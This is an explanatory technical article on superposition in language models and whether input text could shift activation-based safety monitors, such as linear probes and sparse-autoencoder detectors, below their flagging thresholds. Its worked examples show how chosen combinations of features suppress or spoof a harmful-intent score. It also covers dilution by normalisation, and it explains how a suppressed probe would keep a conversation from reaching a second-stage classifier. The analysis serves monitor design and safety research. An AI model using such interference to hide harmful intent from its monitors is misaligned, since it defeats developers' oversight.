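# Can inputs exploit interference between superposed features to blind activation-based safety monitors?

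## Superposed features and the monitors that read them

A large language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers at each of its layers, and uses these lists to compute the next token. An activation-based safety monitor is a small detector that reads the lists while the model runs and flags signs of something the developer wants to catch, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack. Other safety filters read the conversation's text instead.

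A harmful request might also be in French, ask for a table, mention sailing, and come at the end of a long conversation about tax. The model represents all of these properties in the same list of numbers as the harmful intent, and the list is too short to keep them fully apart. An unusual combination of the other properties might therefore lower the reading of a monitor for harmful intent so far that the intent goes undetected. Whether this can happen depends on how models pack many properties into few numbers, and on how a monitor gets one of them back out.

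### Features as directions

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. It has d entries, so it is a vector in d-dimensional space. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, d is 4,096. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is in French" or "asks for harm". In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat a feature's value as depending only on the text, not on what any model computes from it. This suits monitoring because it lets us say that harmful intent was present in the text and the monitor missed it.

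According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model writes each feature into the activation as a direction. Every feature j has a fixed vector vⱼ, its feature direction, and the model adds that vector in when the feature is active, scaled by how strongly it is active. Write aⱼ for the strength (zero when the feature is absent) and m for the number of features, and the activation h is a sum:

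h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that only this last step is linear. Working out from the text whether someone is asking for something harmful can take any amount of nonlinear computation.

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether an image network's activations add when objects are combined. They added the activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum roughly matched the activation for one picture showing both. Photographs of a dog and a cat gave a similar result. Over ten further examples, the match beat a baseline in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels.

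The evidence that language models represent features as directions is good for many features and bad for a few. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, since models represent the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. The weak form has plenty of support, but finding a direction for one concept in one model is little evidence that another concept, or the same concept in a later model, has one. The results also depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear detectors told white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy.

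A monitor needs only one such direction, for the concept it detects. Researchers have found directions for harmful behaviour and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, according to the survey. So the sum is a reasonable working model here, but it needs to be checked again for each new monitor.

### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. Text surely has more than 4,096 properties worth representing. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap a little. The overlaps can stay small because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. But when one feature is active, the readings for features with overlapping directions change too. Interference is the part of a feature's reading that comes from other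 active features.

Sparsity limits interference between features. Hardly any text is about Martin Luther King or sailing, for example, so the number of features active at once (k) is small and most possible collisions seldom happen.

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic and Harvard, demonstrated the trade in a network small enough to draw. The input x is a made-up list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a shorter list h = Wx and then rebuilds it as

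x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a learned offset for each feature. The columns of W are the feature directions and h is the activation, just as in the sum above. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the features that the experimenters rank as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on the sparsity S. If all five features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90% it stores all five, as the points of a pentagon. Runs with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions showed the same pattern. Without the ReLU, the network is purely linear and never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions,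 because it cannot filter out the interference.

The arithmetic of an idealised pentagon shows why the scheme works and how it breaks. Five arrows of length 1, one per feature, are spaced 72 degrees apart. The overlap of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for non-neighbours. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. An offset of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' readings and ReLU removes the negative ones, leaving only the active feature, reduced to 0.69.

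When two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the offset pushes below zero, so both vanish from the output. The feature between them receives 0.31 from each, 0.62 in all, and stays above zero after the offset. The output therefore contains only this feature, which was not active in the input.

With S at 90%, two or more of the five features are active together on only about 8% of inputs, so the average error stays tolerable. Someone who chooses the inputs need not keep to that rate. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a network errs).

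How far this carries over to large language models is less settled than is usually implied. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in real language models, in quantitative agreement with a toy model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their small networks. Some superposition is hard to avoid if models represent nearly as many concepts as they seem to, but it is uncertain which directions overlap and by how much, and the pentagon geometry of a toy model can't settle that.

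### From activation to flag

The simplest monitor is a linear probe, whose score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Its builders collect conversations, label each one harmful or harmless, run them through the model, and save the activations from one layer, often somewhere in the middle. They then fit d weights, which form the probe vector w, and an offset b, so that the score

s = w·h + b

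comes out high on the harmful examples and low on the rest. In use, the model processes a new prompt, the probe takes the activation at the same layer, multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the monitor raises a flag.

A prompt has many tokens and therefore many activations, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them. The simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried on cyberattack requests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* averages the score over the whole prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead score the exchange token by token while the model is still writing its reply.

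This training doesn't force the probe vector w to point along the feature direction for harmful intent, so Garg and colleagues distinguish the two. The model writes the feature into its activations along the feature direction, and the monitor uses the probe vector to read it out. A good probe vector can differ a lot from the feature direction.

Another design puts a sparse autoencoder (SAE) between the activation and the score. An SAE is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in effect an attempt to undo the superposition. Its encoder computes

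z = σ(Eh + c)

where E and c are learned weights and offsets, and z has many more entries than h, nearly all of them zero. Each entry is a latent. Many latents respond to one recognisable concept, and researchers label them accordingly. The function σ does the zeroing. In the SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, it passes a value through if the value exceeds a cutoff learned for that latent, and outputs zero otherwise. A decoder then turns z back into an approximation of h. Training an SAE takes no labels, only a great many activations, an error term for bad reconstructions and a penalty on the number of active latents.

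The monitor works on z and doesn't use the decoder. It can raise a flag whenever a single latent with a suitable label passes a threshold, or it can feed a group of latents to a small classifier trained on labelled examples. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) takes the second approach to label the topic of every token as a model writes, mostly keeping 150 latents at each of ten layers.

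The interpretability company Goodfire built an SAE monitor for the Japanese firm Rakuten to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' messages. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how each message goes through a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that runs beside the main model. The SAE encodes the copy's layer 12 activations into 32,768 latents, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) labels each token as a type of personal data or none. Because the monitor reads activations from this copy rather than from the model that answers the user, interference may differ between the two models.

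Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or linear probes make better detectors. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Goodfire found that SAEs did better at detecting personal data when monitors were trained on synthetic messages and tested on real ones. The DeepMind result is more relevant to monitors for harmful intent because it tested that task.

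### Thresholds, errors and why developers accept them

A monitor misses a harmful request when the request's score stays below the threshold, and it raises a false alarm when a harmless request's score passes it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. In a 2026 post on the cybersecurity classifiers of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes this tradeoff as a "safety margin". The company made the margin wider than for earlier models, blocking more harmless requests to be more confident of catching the dangerous ones. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms the most weight when they set their threshold, presumably because nearly all traffic is innocent and even a low rate of false alarms would annoy a lot of people.

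Interference changes a monitor's output when it moves a score across the threshold. Suppression lowers a score so that the monitor misses a concept that is present, and spoofing raises a score so that it reports one that is absent. In the pentagon example, interference suppressed the two active features and spoofed the one between them at the same time. The amount of interference needed depends on how far the score would otherwise be from the threshold. A blatant request that scores far above the threshold can lose much of its score and still be flagged.

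Developers tolerate the errors because these monitors are fast and need little extra computation. The model already computes the activations to produce its answer, so a linear probe adds little more than a weighted sum and can score a token almost as soon as the model has processed it. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes did about as well as a Gemini 2.5 Flash model prompted for the same task, at over 10,000 times lower cost. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes how a probe in an AI agent can flag a malicious request before the agent acts on it.

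Such monitors are in production. Google has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 (a published report on the model's abilities and safeguards) describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use. The probe passes only the conversations it flags to a separate language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether a conversation is blocked. Suppressing the probe's score would therefore keep a conversation from reaching the separate model.

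### What blinding a monitor would take

An input can blind a monitor through interference only if three claims are true. It helps to consider them separately, because evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for all three.

For an attack to work, interference from some combination of active features must be able to shift the monitor's score past the threshold. Whether such a combination exists depends on the geometry of the feature directions and the probe vector (or the SAE). Researchers can check this with algebra or by adding vectors directly to an activation, without a prompt.

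An input has to be able to produce that combination, and a user controls the strengths aⱼ only indirectly, through text. Many combinations probably don't correspond to any text a person could write, and text that activates the intended features will usually activate others, which add their own interference.

A successful attack must also preserve the harmful behaviour. The model's later layers process the same activation as the monitor. If the interference also obscures the harmful intent in those layers, the model may answer a milder question or produce nothing coherent, and the monitor's failure to flag the input then matters very little. But the later layers don't have to read the activation through w. They have their own weights and nonlinear filters, so a feature that no longer shows up in the monitor's score can still affect what the model does.

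## How other active features shift a linear probe's score

Combining the formula for a linear probe's score with the one for the activation gives each feature's effect on the score. Let feature i be the monitored one, here harmful intent. Replacing h in s = w·h + b with a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ and multiplying out gives

s = aᵢ(w·vᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(w·vⱼ) + b

The term aᵢ(w·vᵢ) is the signal, the strength of the harmful-intent feature times the overlap between its direction and the probe vector. This overlap is positive for a working probe. The sum over all other features j is the interference, to which each feature contributes its own strength times a fixed number, w·vⱼ.

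An active feature j lowers the score when w·vⱼ is negative, which Garg and colleagues call negative interference, and raises it when w·vⱼ is positive. Enough negative interference suppresses a harmful intent that is present, while enough positive interference spoofs one that is absent. The contributions add up, so ten features with an overlap of only −0.05 each, all at strength 1, lower the score by 0.5. In ordinary text, the signs are mixed and much of the interference cancels.

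*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the special case in which the probe vector equals the feature direction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows any probe vector and adds a residual term, w·ξ, where ξ is the part of the activation that the listed features don't account for.

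### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two entries and the feature direction for harmful intent is (1, 0). The probe vector is also (1, 0), the offset is zero and the threshold is 0.5. Two other features, sailing and tax, have directions (−0.3, 0.954) and (−0.4, −0.917). All three directions have length 1. The probe uses only the first entry, so its overlaps with sailing and tax are −0.3 and −0.4.

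A text with only harmful intent active, at strength 1, scores 1. Adding sailing lowers the score to 0.7, and adding tax instead lowers it to 0.6, so the monitor still flags both texts. With all three features active at strength 1, the activation is (0.3, 0.037) and the score is 0.3, so the monitor misses the text even though the harmful intent is as strong as before.

Reversing the signs of the two other directions produces a false alarm. If poetry has the direction (0.3, −0.954) and cooking has (0.4, 0.917), a text that contains both and no harmful intent scores 0.7.

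Changing the probe vector to (1, 0.314) removes its overlap with sailing but worsens its overlap with tax. The reading for harmful intent stays at 1, and the overlap with sailing becomes almost exactly zero (−0.3 + 0.314 × 0.954). The overlap with tax goes from −0.4 to about −0.69 (−0.4 − 0.314 × 0.917).

| Active features, all at strength 1 | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (1, 0.314) |
|---|---|---|
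| Harmful intent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmful intent, sailing | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Harmful intent, tax | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Harmful intent, sailing, tax | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Poetry, cooking | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The tilted probe is better than the original at detecting harmful texts about sailing but worse on harmful texts about tax, which the tax topic alone can now cause it to miss. It barely improves on the two combinations that fooled the original probe. Whether the tilt is worth having depends on how often each topic comes up.

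No tilt of the probe can cancel both sailing and tax while still detecting harmful intent, because a vector at right angles to both would be at right angles to the entire plane, including the harmful-intent direction. A third dimension could give the probe room to cancel both. In d dimensions, a probe vector can cancel at most d − 1 independent directions and still detect its own feature, so when a model stores many more features than it has dimensions, some overlaps usually remain.

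### Probe vectors and feature directions

Two feature directions can overlap without causing any interference. With the tilted probe, harmful intent and sailing still overlap by −0.3, but sailing no longer affects the score. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". The two feature directions are not at right angles, but each probe vector is at right angles to the *other* feature's direction, so both readings are perfect.

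Conversely, a feature with the direction (0, 1), at right angles to harmful intent, doesn't change the original probe's score but adds 0.31 to the tilted probe's score.

The overlap that matters for a monitor is w·vⱼ, the dot product of the probe vector w and another feature's direction vⱼ. Much of the literature instead measures the overlap between feature directions, which is the usual definition of interference. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for example, uses this definition. The two quantities agree when the probe vector is the monitored feature's direction, but otherwise they can differ widely.

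Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes can read features accurately even when the feature directions point in similar directions and each probe vector is nearly at right angles to its own feature direction. Their construction starts with one vector per feature, all nearly at right angles to each other, and uses each as both feature direction and probe vector. It then adds one long vector to every feature direction and a second long vector to every probe vector. The readings hardly change, because the two added vectors barely overlap with each other or with the originals. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and a probe vector and its own feature direction have a cosine of only about 0.1. The construction fails if every vector must have a length close to 1. In that case, accurate readings require each probe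 vector to line up with its feature direction and different feature directions to be nearly at right angles.

Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two recording channels. One picks up a brain signal plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best weights are 1 and −1, because subtracting the second channel from the first leaves only the brain signal. The second channel gets as much weight as the first, although it contains no brain signal. The subtraction works as long as the heartbeat reaches both channels equally. Anything that reached only the second channel would enter the result with its sign reversed, as tax does with the tilted probe.

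How far a real probe tilts depends on how its builders fit it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two standard methods. The first subtracts the average activation on examples without the behaviour from the average on examples with it. If the examples come in pairs that differ only in the behaviour, everything the pairs share cancels, and the result points roughly along the feature direction, like (1, 0) in the example. The second method is logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two groups. If sailing varies a lot among the examples, these weights will tilt away from it.

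*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) treats this tilt as a weakness of logistic regression because the paper aims to find the direction along which a model represents whether a statement is true, and a tilted vector estimates that direction less well. In its tests, probes built from differences of averages were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions had more effect on the model's outputs. The tilt is useful for a monitor if it cancels interference that will also be present when the monitor is used.

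But fitting can only cancel interference from features that vary in the training examples. If the examples often mention sailing and never tax, training doesn't penalise an overlap of −0.69 with tax. Some of the probe's tilt may also not cancel any interference. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that probes fitted by ordinary least squares, with no penalty on large weights, put most of their weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary and which the network doesn't use. These weights add little error on data like the training set, but an input that moved the activation along those directions would shift the score whether or not the feature the probe is meant to detect was present.

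Cancelling a large overlap also magnifies the residual and much of the remaining interference, because it requires a longer probe vector. To remove an overlap of 0.3 while keeping the signal at 1, the probe vector has to be about 5% longer than the feature direction. For an overlap of 0.9, it has to be 2.3 times as long.

### What an offset or threshold can absorb

The offset b is constant, so it can cancel interference that is the same for every input. If every conversation activates a "this is a chat" feature that lowers the score by 0.2, fitting the probe will add 0.2 back.

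When the example contains only harmful intent, sailing and tax, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 sorts all eight combinations correctly, because the lowest score with harmful intent is 0.3 and the highest score without it is zero. Once poetry and cooking are added, some harmless texts score 0.7 and some harmful ones score 0.3, so any threshold low enough to flag those harmful texts also flags the harmless ones. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives a general condition for recovering the active features: the largest reading of any absent feature must be below the smallest reading of any present one.

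The pentagon network used a negative offset and ReLU to remove small spurious readings. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes the same method for neural networks in general. This method doesn't help a monitor that only decides whether to flag a text, because ReLU never reverses the order of two scores. If a harmless text scores higher than a harmful one before ReLU, the harmful text can't score higher afterwards. Garg and colleagues use this argument to prove that an offset and an order-preserving function do not substantially increase the number of features that linear probes can tell apart.

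Sometimes two inputs with different active features produce the same activation, and no monitor that reads only that activation, linear or not, can tell them apart. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane at 120 degrees, so that each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. If all three are active at equal strength, they sum to zero, and the activation is identical to that of an input with no active features.

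Such a collision also hides the harmful intent from the model's later layers. The miss in the example, with an activation of (0.3, 0.037), comes close to this. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, however, interference can bring the probe's weighted sum to zero while leaving the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged, and later layers could still find the harmful intent there. Blinding a monitor while preserving the model's behaviour is therefore more plausible in a large model than a two-dimensional drawing suggests.

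### Dilution by normalisation

A score can also fall when no feature has a negative overlap with the probe vector, because most current language models rescale activations with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. As *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) explains, this gives every d-dimensional vector a length of √d. A learned gain then multiplies each entry, but the gains are the same for every token, so they can't restore the length that a particular activation had before. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) makes this point about RMSNorm inside the attention mechanism.

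If k features are active, all at strength 1, and their directions have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, their sum has a length of about √k. Normalisation multiplies this sum by √d/√k, so a probe vector of length 1 that points along one of the features gives a reading of about √(d/k). With d = 4,096, the reading is 64 when the feature is active alone, 32 with four active features, 16 with sixteen, and 8 with sixty-four. A monitor with a threshold of 20 therefore flags the feature when four are active but misses it when sixteen are, even though no other feature has interfered with it.

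Vompa points out that normalisation rescales signal and interference by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change and the information is as easy to separate as before. Dilution is a problem only for a monitor that compares the rescaled score with a fixed threshold, as nearly all monitors do. Normalisation has the opposite effect on a text with unusually few active features, where it inflates the readings, including the interference.

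The 1/√k rule assumes features of equal strength. In general, a feature's share of the activation's length is its strength divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared strengths. A feature at strength 1 therefore keeps about 32% of its reading alongside either one other feature at strength 3 or nine others at strength 1. Real activations can be very uneven. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that in Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, two older open models, a few huge entries dominate the normalisation at certain tokens. After normalisation, the activations of two such tokens become extremely similar, which leaves little information for a probe to read there.

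Dilution and interference can lower a score at the same time. If sailing and tax have the same overlaps of −0.3 and −0.4 with harmful intent, but the rest of each direction lies in its own dimension, the three features together still score 0.3. Their sum has a length of 1.36, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the score to 0.22. In the two-dimensional version, sailing and tax also largely cancel each other, so the sum has a length of only 0.30 and the same rescaling would raise the score to 0.99. Rescaling therefore restores the score when interference has shrunk the whole activation. With thousands of dimensions, extra features will more often make the activation longer.

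Whether dilution affects a monitor depends on where its probe reads. In most language models, the activation that passes from layer to layer is not normalised. Each layer normalises a copy before using it, so a probe on the original avoids this step. Probe builders may also apply their own normalisation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* shifts and scales the activations to zero mean and unit variance before fitting its logistic regression, then applies the same shift and scale to new samples. This causes no dilution because it doesn't force each activation to a fixed length.

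### Interference that helps

Interference can also make a reading more accurate. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network like Elhage and colleagues', but on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions. For example, "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas", which usually makes that reading more accurate because the two words often appear in the same passage.

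For some words, the network depends on help from the other words that usually appear with them. It barely reconstructs "Beatles" when given that word alone, but it does much better in real passages. In 81% of the test passages that contain "Beatles", the reconstructed value was closer to the true value than it was for the word alone. When the words that usually accompany "Beatles" appear without it, a negative bias and ReLU remove the false signal for "Beatles".

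If a language model stores harmful intent in this way, part of a probe's score may come from features that usually accompany it, such as technical vocabulary. A harmful request without those features would then score low even with no negative interference, because their contribution would be missing. Prieto and colleagues note that in their linear case, interference aligns less well with the signal when features occur together in different patterns than in training. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of such a combination.

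Training may produce the most overlap between features that rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues observed that such features tend to share the same small group of dimensions. Shi and colleagues explain that two features can point in opposite directions with little practical interference as long as they are rarely active at once. A developer who measured interference on ordinary text would therefore see few cases of these features interfering. The evidence comes from toy networks, and Prieto and colleagues say that theirs does not capture the full richness of a language model's representations. Still, it is a good reason to expect more interference from rare combinations of features than from common ones.

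### Where the sum over features fails

The formula s = w·h + b gives the probe's score exactly for any activation h, but writing h as a sum of fixed directions with independent strengths is an approximation.

Some features take up more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. The contribution of "day" to a probe's score then depends on the position on the circle, not just on the feature's strength and a fixed overlap with the probe. A mention of Tuesday might raise the score and a mention of Friday lower it. Shi and colleagues also describe quantities, such as counts, that models represent along curves. It is unsettled how common such features are, and some may be groups of features that each have a single direction. In the network Prieto and colleagues studied, each month was a separate on-or-off input with its own direction. The months still formed a circle,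 because some months appear together in text more often than others.

The sum also lets each strength vary independently. In a real model, earlier layers compute all the strengths from the same text, so adding a paragraph about tax may change how strongly the model represents harmful intent. If that lowers aᵢ, the score would fall without any interference. A lower score alone doesn't show whether interference or a lower aᵢ caused it. The difference matters for what the model is likely to do next, because a lower aᵢ also gives later layers a weaker signal of harmful intent.

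## How much interference the geometry allows in typical and worst cases

In an activation with 4,096 dimensions, two random feature directions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. One overlap of that size hardly moves a monitor's score, but a hundred of them can move it a lot or very little, depending mostly on their signs.

Suppose the probe vector is the feature direction for harmful intent and has length 1, so harmful intent at strength 1 adds 1 to the score. Suppose 100 other features are also active at strength 1. If the signs of their overlaps with the probe are random, most of the interference cancels, leaving a total of about 0.16, positive or negative. If all 100 overlaps are negative, the interference totals about −1.25, which more than cancels the 1 added by harmful intent.

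The overlap of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/d, so its typical size is 1/√d. The variances of independent overlaps add, so the sum of k overlaps has a typical size of √(k/d). For d = 4096 and k = 100, this is 10/64, or about 0.16. If all 100 overlaps have the same sign, their sizes add instead. The average size of an overlap is about 0.8/√d, so the sum is then about 1.25.

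Vompa approximates the total interference with a normal distribution. Interference of more than 0.5, half the signal, is 3.2 standard deviations from the mean and occurs in about 0.14% of random combinations. A total of −1.25 is eight standard deviations from the mean and would practically never occur by chance. But someone who could pick the active features wouldn't need 100 of them to cancel the signal. If the model stores a million features, the 15 or so with the most negative overlaps are enough, because each contributes about −0.07.

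This arithmetic assumes that an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions, that the directions are random, and that every active feature has strength 1. The figure of one million features is only illustrative.

Some evidence supports the view that activations are sums of fixed features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reason in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if fixed features exist, SAEs of different sizes should find many of the same ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in an SAE with about 4,000 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs.

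Trained directions are not random, but assuming random directions is not pessimistic either. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, consider probe vectors that each read their own feature correctly when it is active alone. For m features in d dimensions, the average squared overlap with other features can't fall below (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), however the directions and probe vectors are arranged. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is therefore at least about 0.0156. One feature can have less overlap than this only if others have more.

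With the best linear probes, interference between random directions is almost exactly at this floor. The 40 published matrices that Borobia and colleagues measured, most of them SAE dictionaries, were between 0.6% and 20% above it. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model were nearly at the floor, so the excess seems to come from what the model learned rather than from fitting an SAE. An SAE's dictionary only estimates a model's feature directions, so the exact percentages may not apply to the model itself.

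### How many dimensions recovery takes

A model with m features, at most k of them active at once, needs enough dimensions to keep every reading close to the true value. How many it needs depends on how the features are read and on which combinations of active features must be read accurately.

Compressed sensing recovers a vector with few non-zero entries from fewer measurements than the vector has entries. Here the vector lists the feature strengths, and the measurements are the d entries of the activation. The classical result is that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover all the strengths exactly, and that a single set of directions works for every combination of k features. However, the recovery is non-linear. The standard method finds the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce a given activation h. This requires a new optimisation for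 each activation, which SAEs only approximate, whereas a linear probe applies the same weights every time.

Roughly, the method works if no weighted sum of 2k or fewer feature directions comes close to cancelling. If two different combinations of k features gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k features that sums to zero. Suitably random directions have this property with high probability. Widely spaced directions can still lack it, as the three cancelling directions of Shi and colleagues show. Applying the classical result to a trained network therefore requires checking that the network's feature directions have the property.

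Linear probes need many more dimensions to give the same kind of assurance. Garg and colleagues require every reading to be within ε of the true strength, for every combination of k features with strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough, and that about k² log(m/k)/log k are necessary whatever directions and probe vectors one chooses. This worst-case guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the combination.

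Vompa proves a typical-case guarantee instead. For any fixed combination of k features, if the directions are then drawn at random, independently of the features' strengths, about k log m dimensions are enough, with high probability, for linear probes to read every feature to within ε.

The table compares the formulas for a million features, using natural logarithms and setting every constant factor to 1.

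| Recovery | Dimensions | 10 active | 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, every combination | k log(m/k) are enough | 115 | 921 |
| Linear, one fixed combination, with high probability | k log m are enough | 138 | 1,382 |
| Linear, every combination | k² log(m/k)/log k are necessary | 500 | 20,000 |
| Linear, every combination | k² log m are enough | 1,382 | 138,000 |

The gap between about 920 and 20,000 dimensions shows how the formulas scale, but it isn't a prediction for a real model. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues holds only if the error ε is larger than √5·k^1.5/√m, where k is the number of active features and m is the total number of features. With 100 active features out of a million, ε would have to exceed 2.24, more than twice the largest strength a feature can have. For errors below 0.5, the bound covers up to 36 active features out of a million. The paper focuses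 mainly on k of the order of log m, which is about 14 for a million features.

The constants also matter for the bounds on how many dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues' construction takes about 2.6 million dimensions for 100 active features and an allowed error of 0.5. That would be enough to give each feature its own dimension.

Vompa's formula also has explicit constants. For the same error and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 15,300 dimensions if all million readings must be right, and about 4,200 if only one monitor's reading matters. A model with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features is therefore close to the limit of this guarantee for a single monitor. The real failure rate for random directions is lower, as the 0.14% above indicates. Vompa also checked the normal approximation in simulations with up to 512 dimensions and 4,096 features, running 40,000 trials per setting.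 The approximation's predictions approached the observed failure rates as failures became rare.

### Where the extra factor of k comes from

Garg and colleagues show that k² log m dimensions are enough if every overlap is kept below ε/k. At most k features interfere with a reading and each contributes less than ε/k, so the total stays below ε even if all the contributions have the same sign. Random directions can achieve this. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2), and there are about m²/2 pairs, so slightly more than 4 log m/μ² dimensions are enough to keep every overlap within μ. Setting μ = ε/k gives 4k² log m/ε².

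Vompa needs only the sum of the overlaps to be small. For a fixed combination, the overlaps are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. The proof takes the average of exp(λI), where I is the interference and λ is any positive number. Because the overlaps are independent, this average is a product of at most k factors, each no larger than exp(λ²/2d). With the best choice of λ, the probability that the interference exceeds ε in either direction is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2k). Summing over all m features bounds the total probability of failure by 2m·exp(−dε²/2k), which is at most δ once d reaches (2k/ε²)·log(2m/δ).

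With random signs, the typical size of the interference is √(k/d), so keeping it below ε requires k/ε² dimensions. When all the signs agree, the interference is about k/√d, and keeping it below ε requires k²/ε² dimensions.

Among m unit vectors in d dimensions, where m is much larger than d, some pair always overlaps by at least about 1/√d, so keeping every overlap below ε/k takes about k²/ε² dimensions. Shi and colleagues caution that this limits only designs in which each probe vector equals its feature direction. It takes more work to show that no other design avoids the k².

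Garg and colleagues arrange the overlaps between probe vectors and feature directions in an m × m table, with a row for each probe vector and a column for each feature direction. The diagonal entries are the overlaps between each probe vector and its own feature, and they have to be close to 1. The rank of the table (the number of independent rows) is at most d, because all the vectors have d entries. But a theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If d is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore be larger than ε/k.

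One large overlap between a probe vector and a feature does little harm. To push a reading off by ε, an adversary needs k large overlaps with the same probe vector, all with the same sign. So the proof applies Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features and finds an interfering pair in each. With a million features and k = 10, for example, each group has about 24,400 features. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then gives a minimum number of interfering pairs overall. This minimum is high enough that some probe vector has at least 2k large overlaps, at least k of which share a sign. If exactly those k features are active, the interference exceeds ε.

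### Choosing the features after the directions

Vompa's guarantee applies to a combination chosen before the directions are drawn at random, whereas the guarantee of Garg and colleagues applies even when the combination is chosen afterward and can depend on the directions. The second order is the realistic one for an attack, because a model's directions stop changing when training ends and every prompt comes later.

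Many combinations of features can fail even if each has only a small chance of failing. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features out of a million. If each combination has a 1% chance of failing when the directions are drawn, an enormous number will probably fail for any given set of directions. To guarantee with the same proof that all combinations work at once, one has to divide the allowed chance of failure by the number of combinations. This replaces log m in Vompa's formula with something like k log(m/k), which brings back the k² factor.

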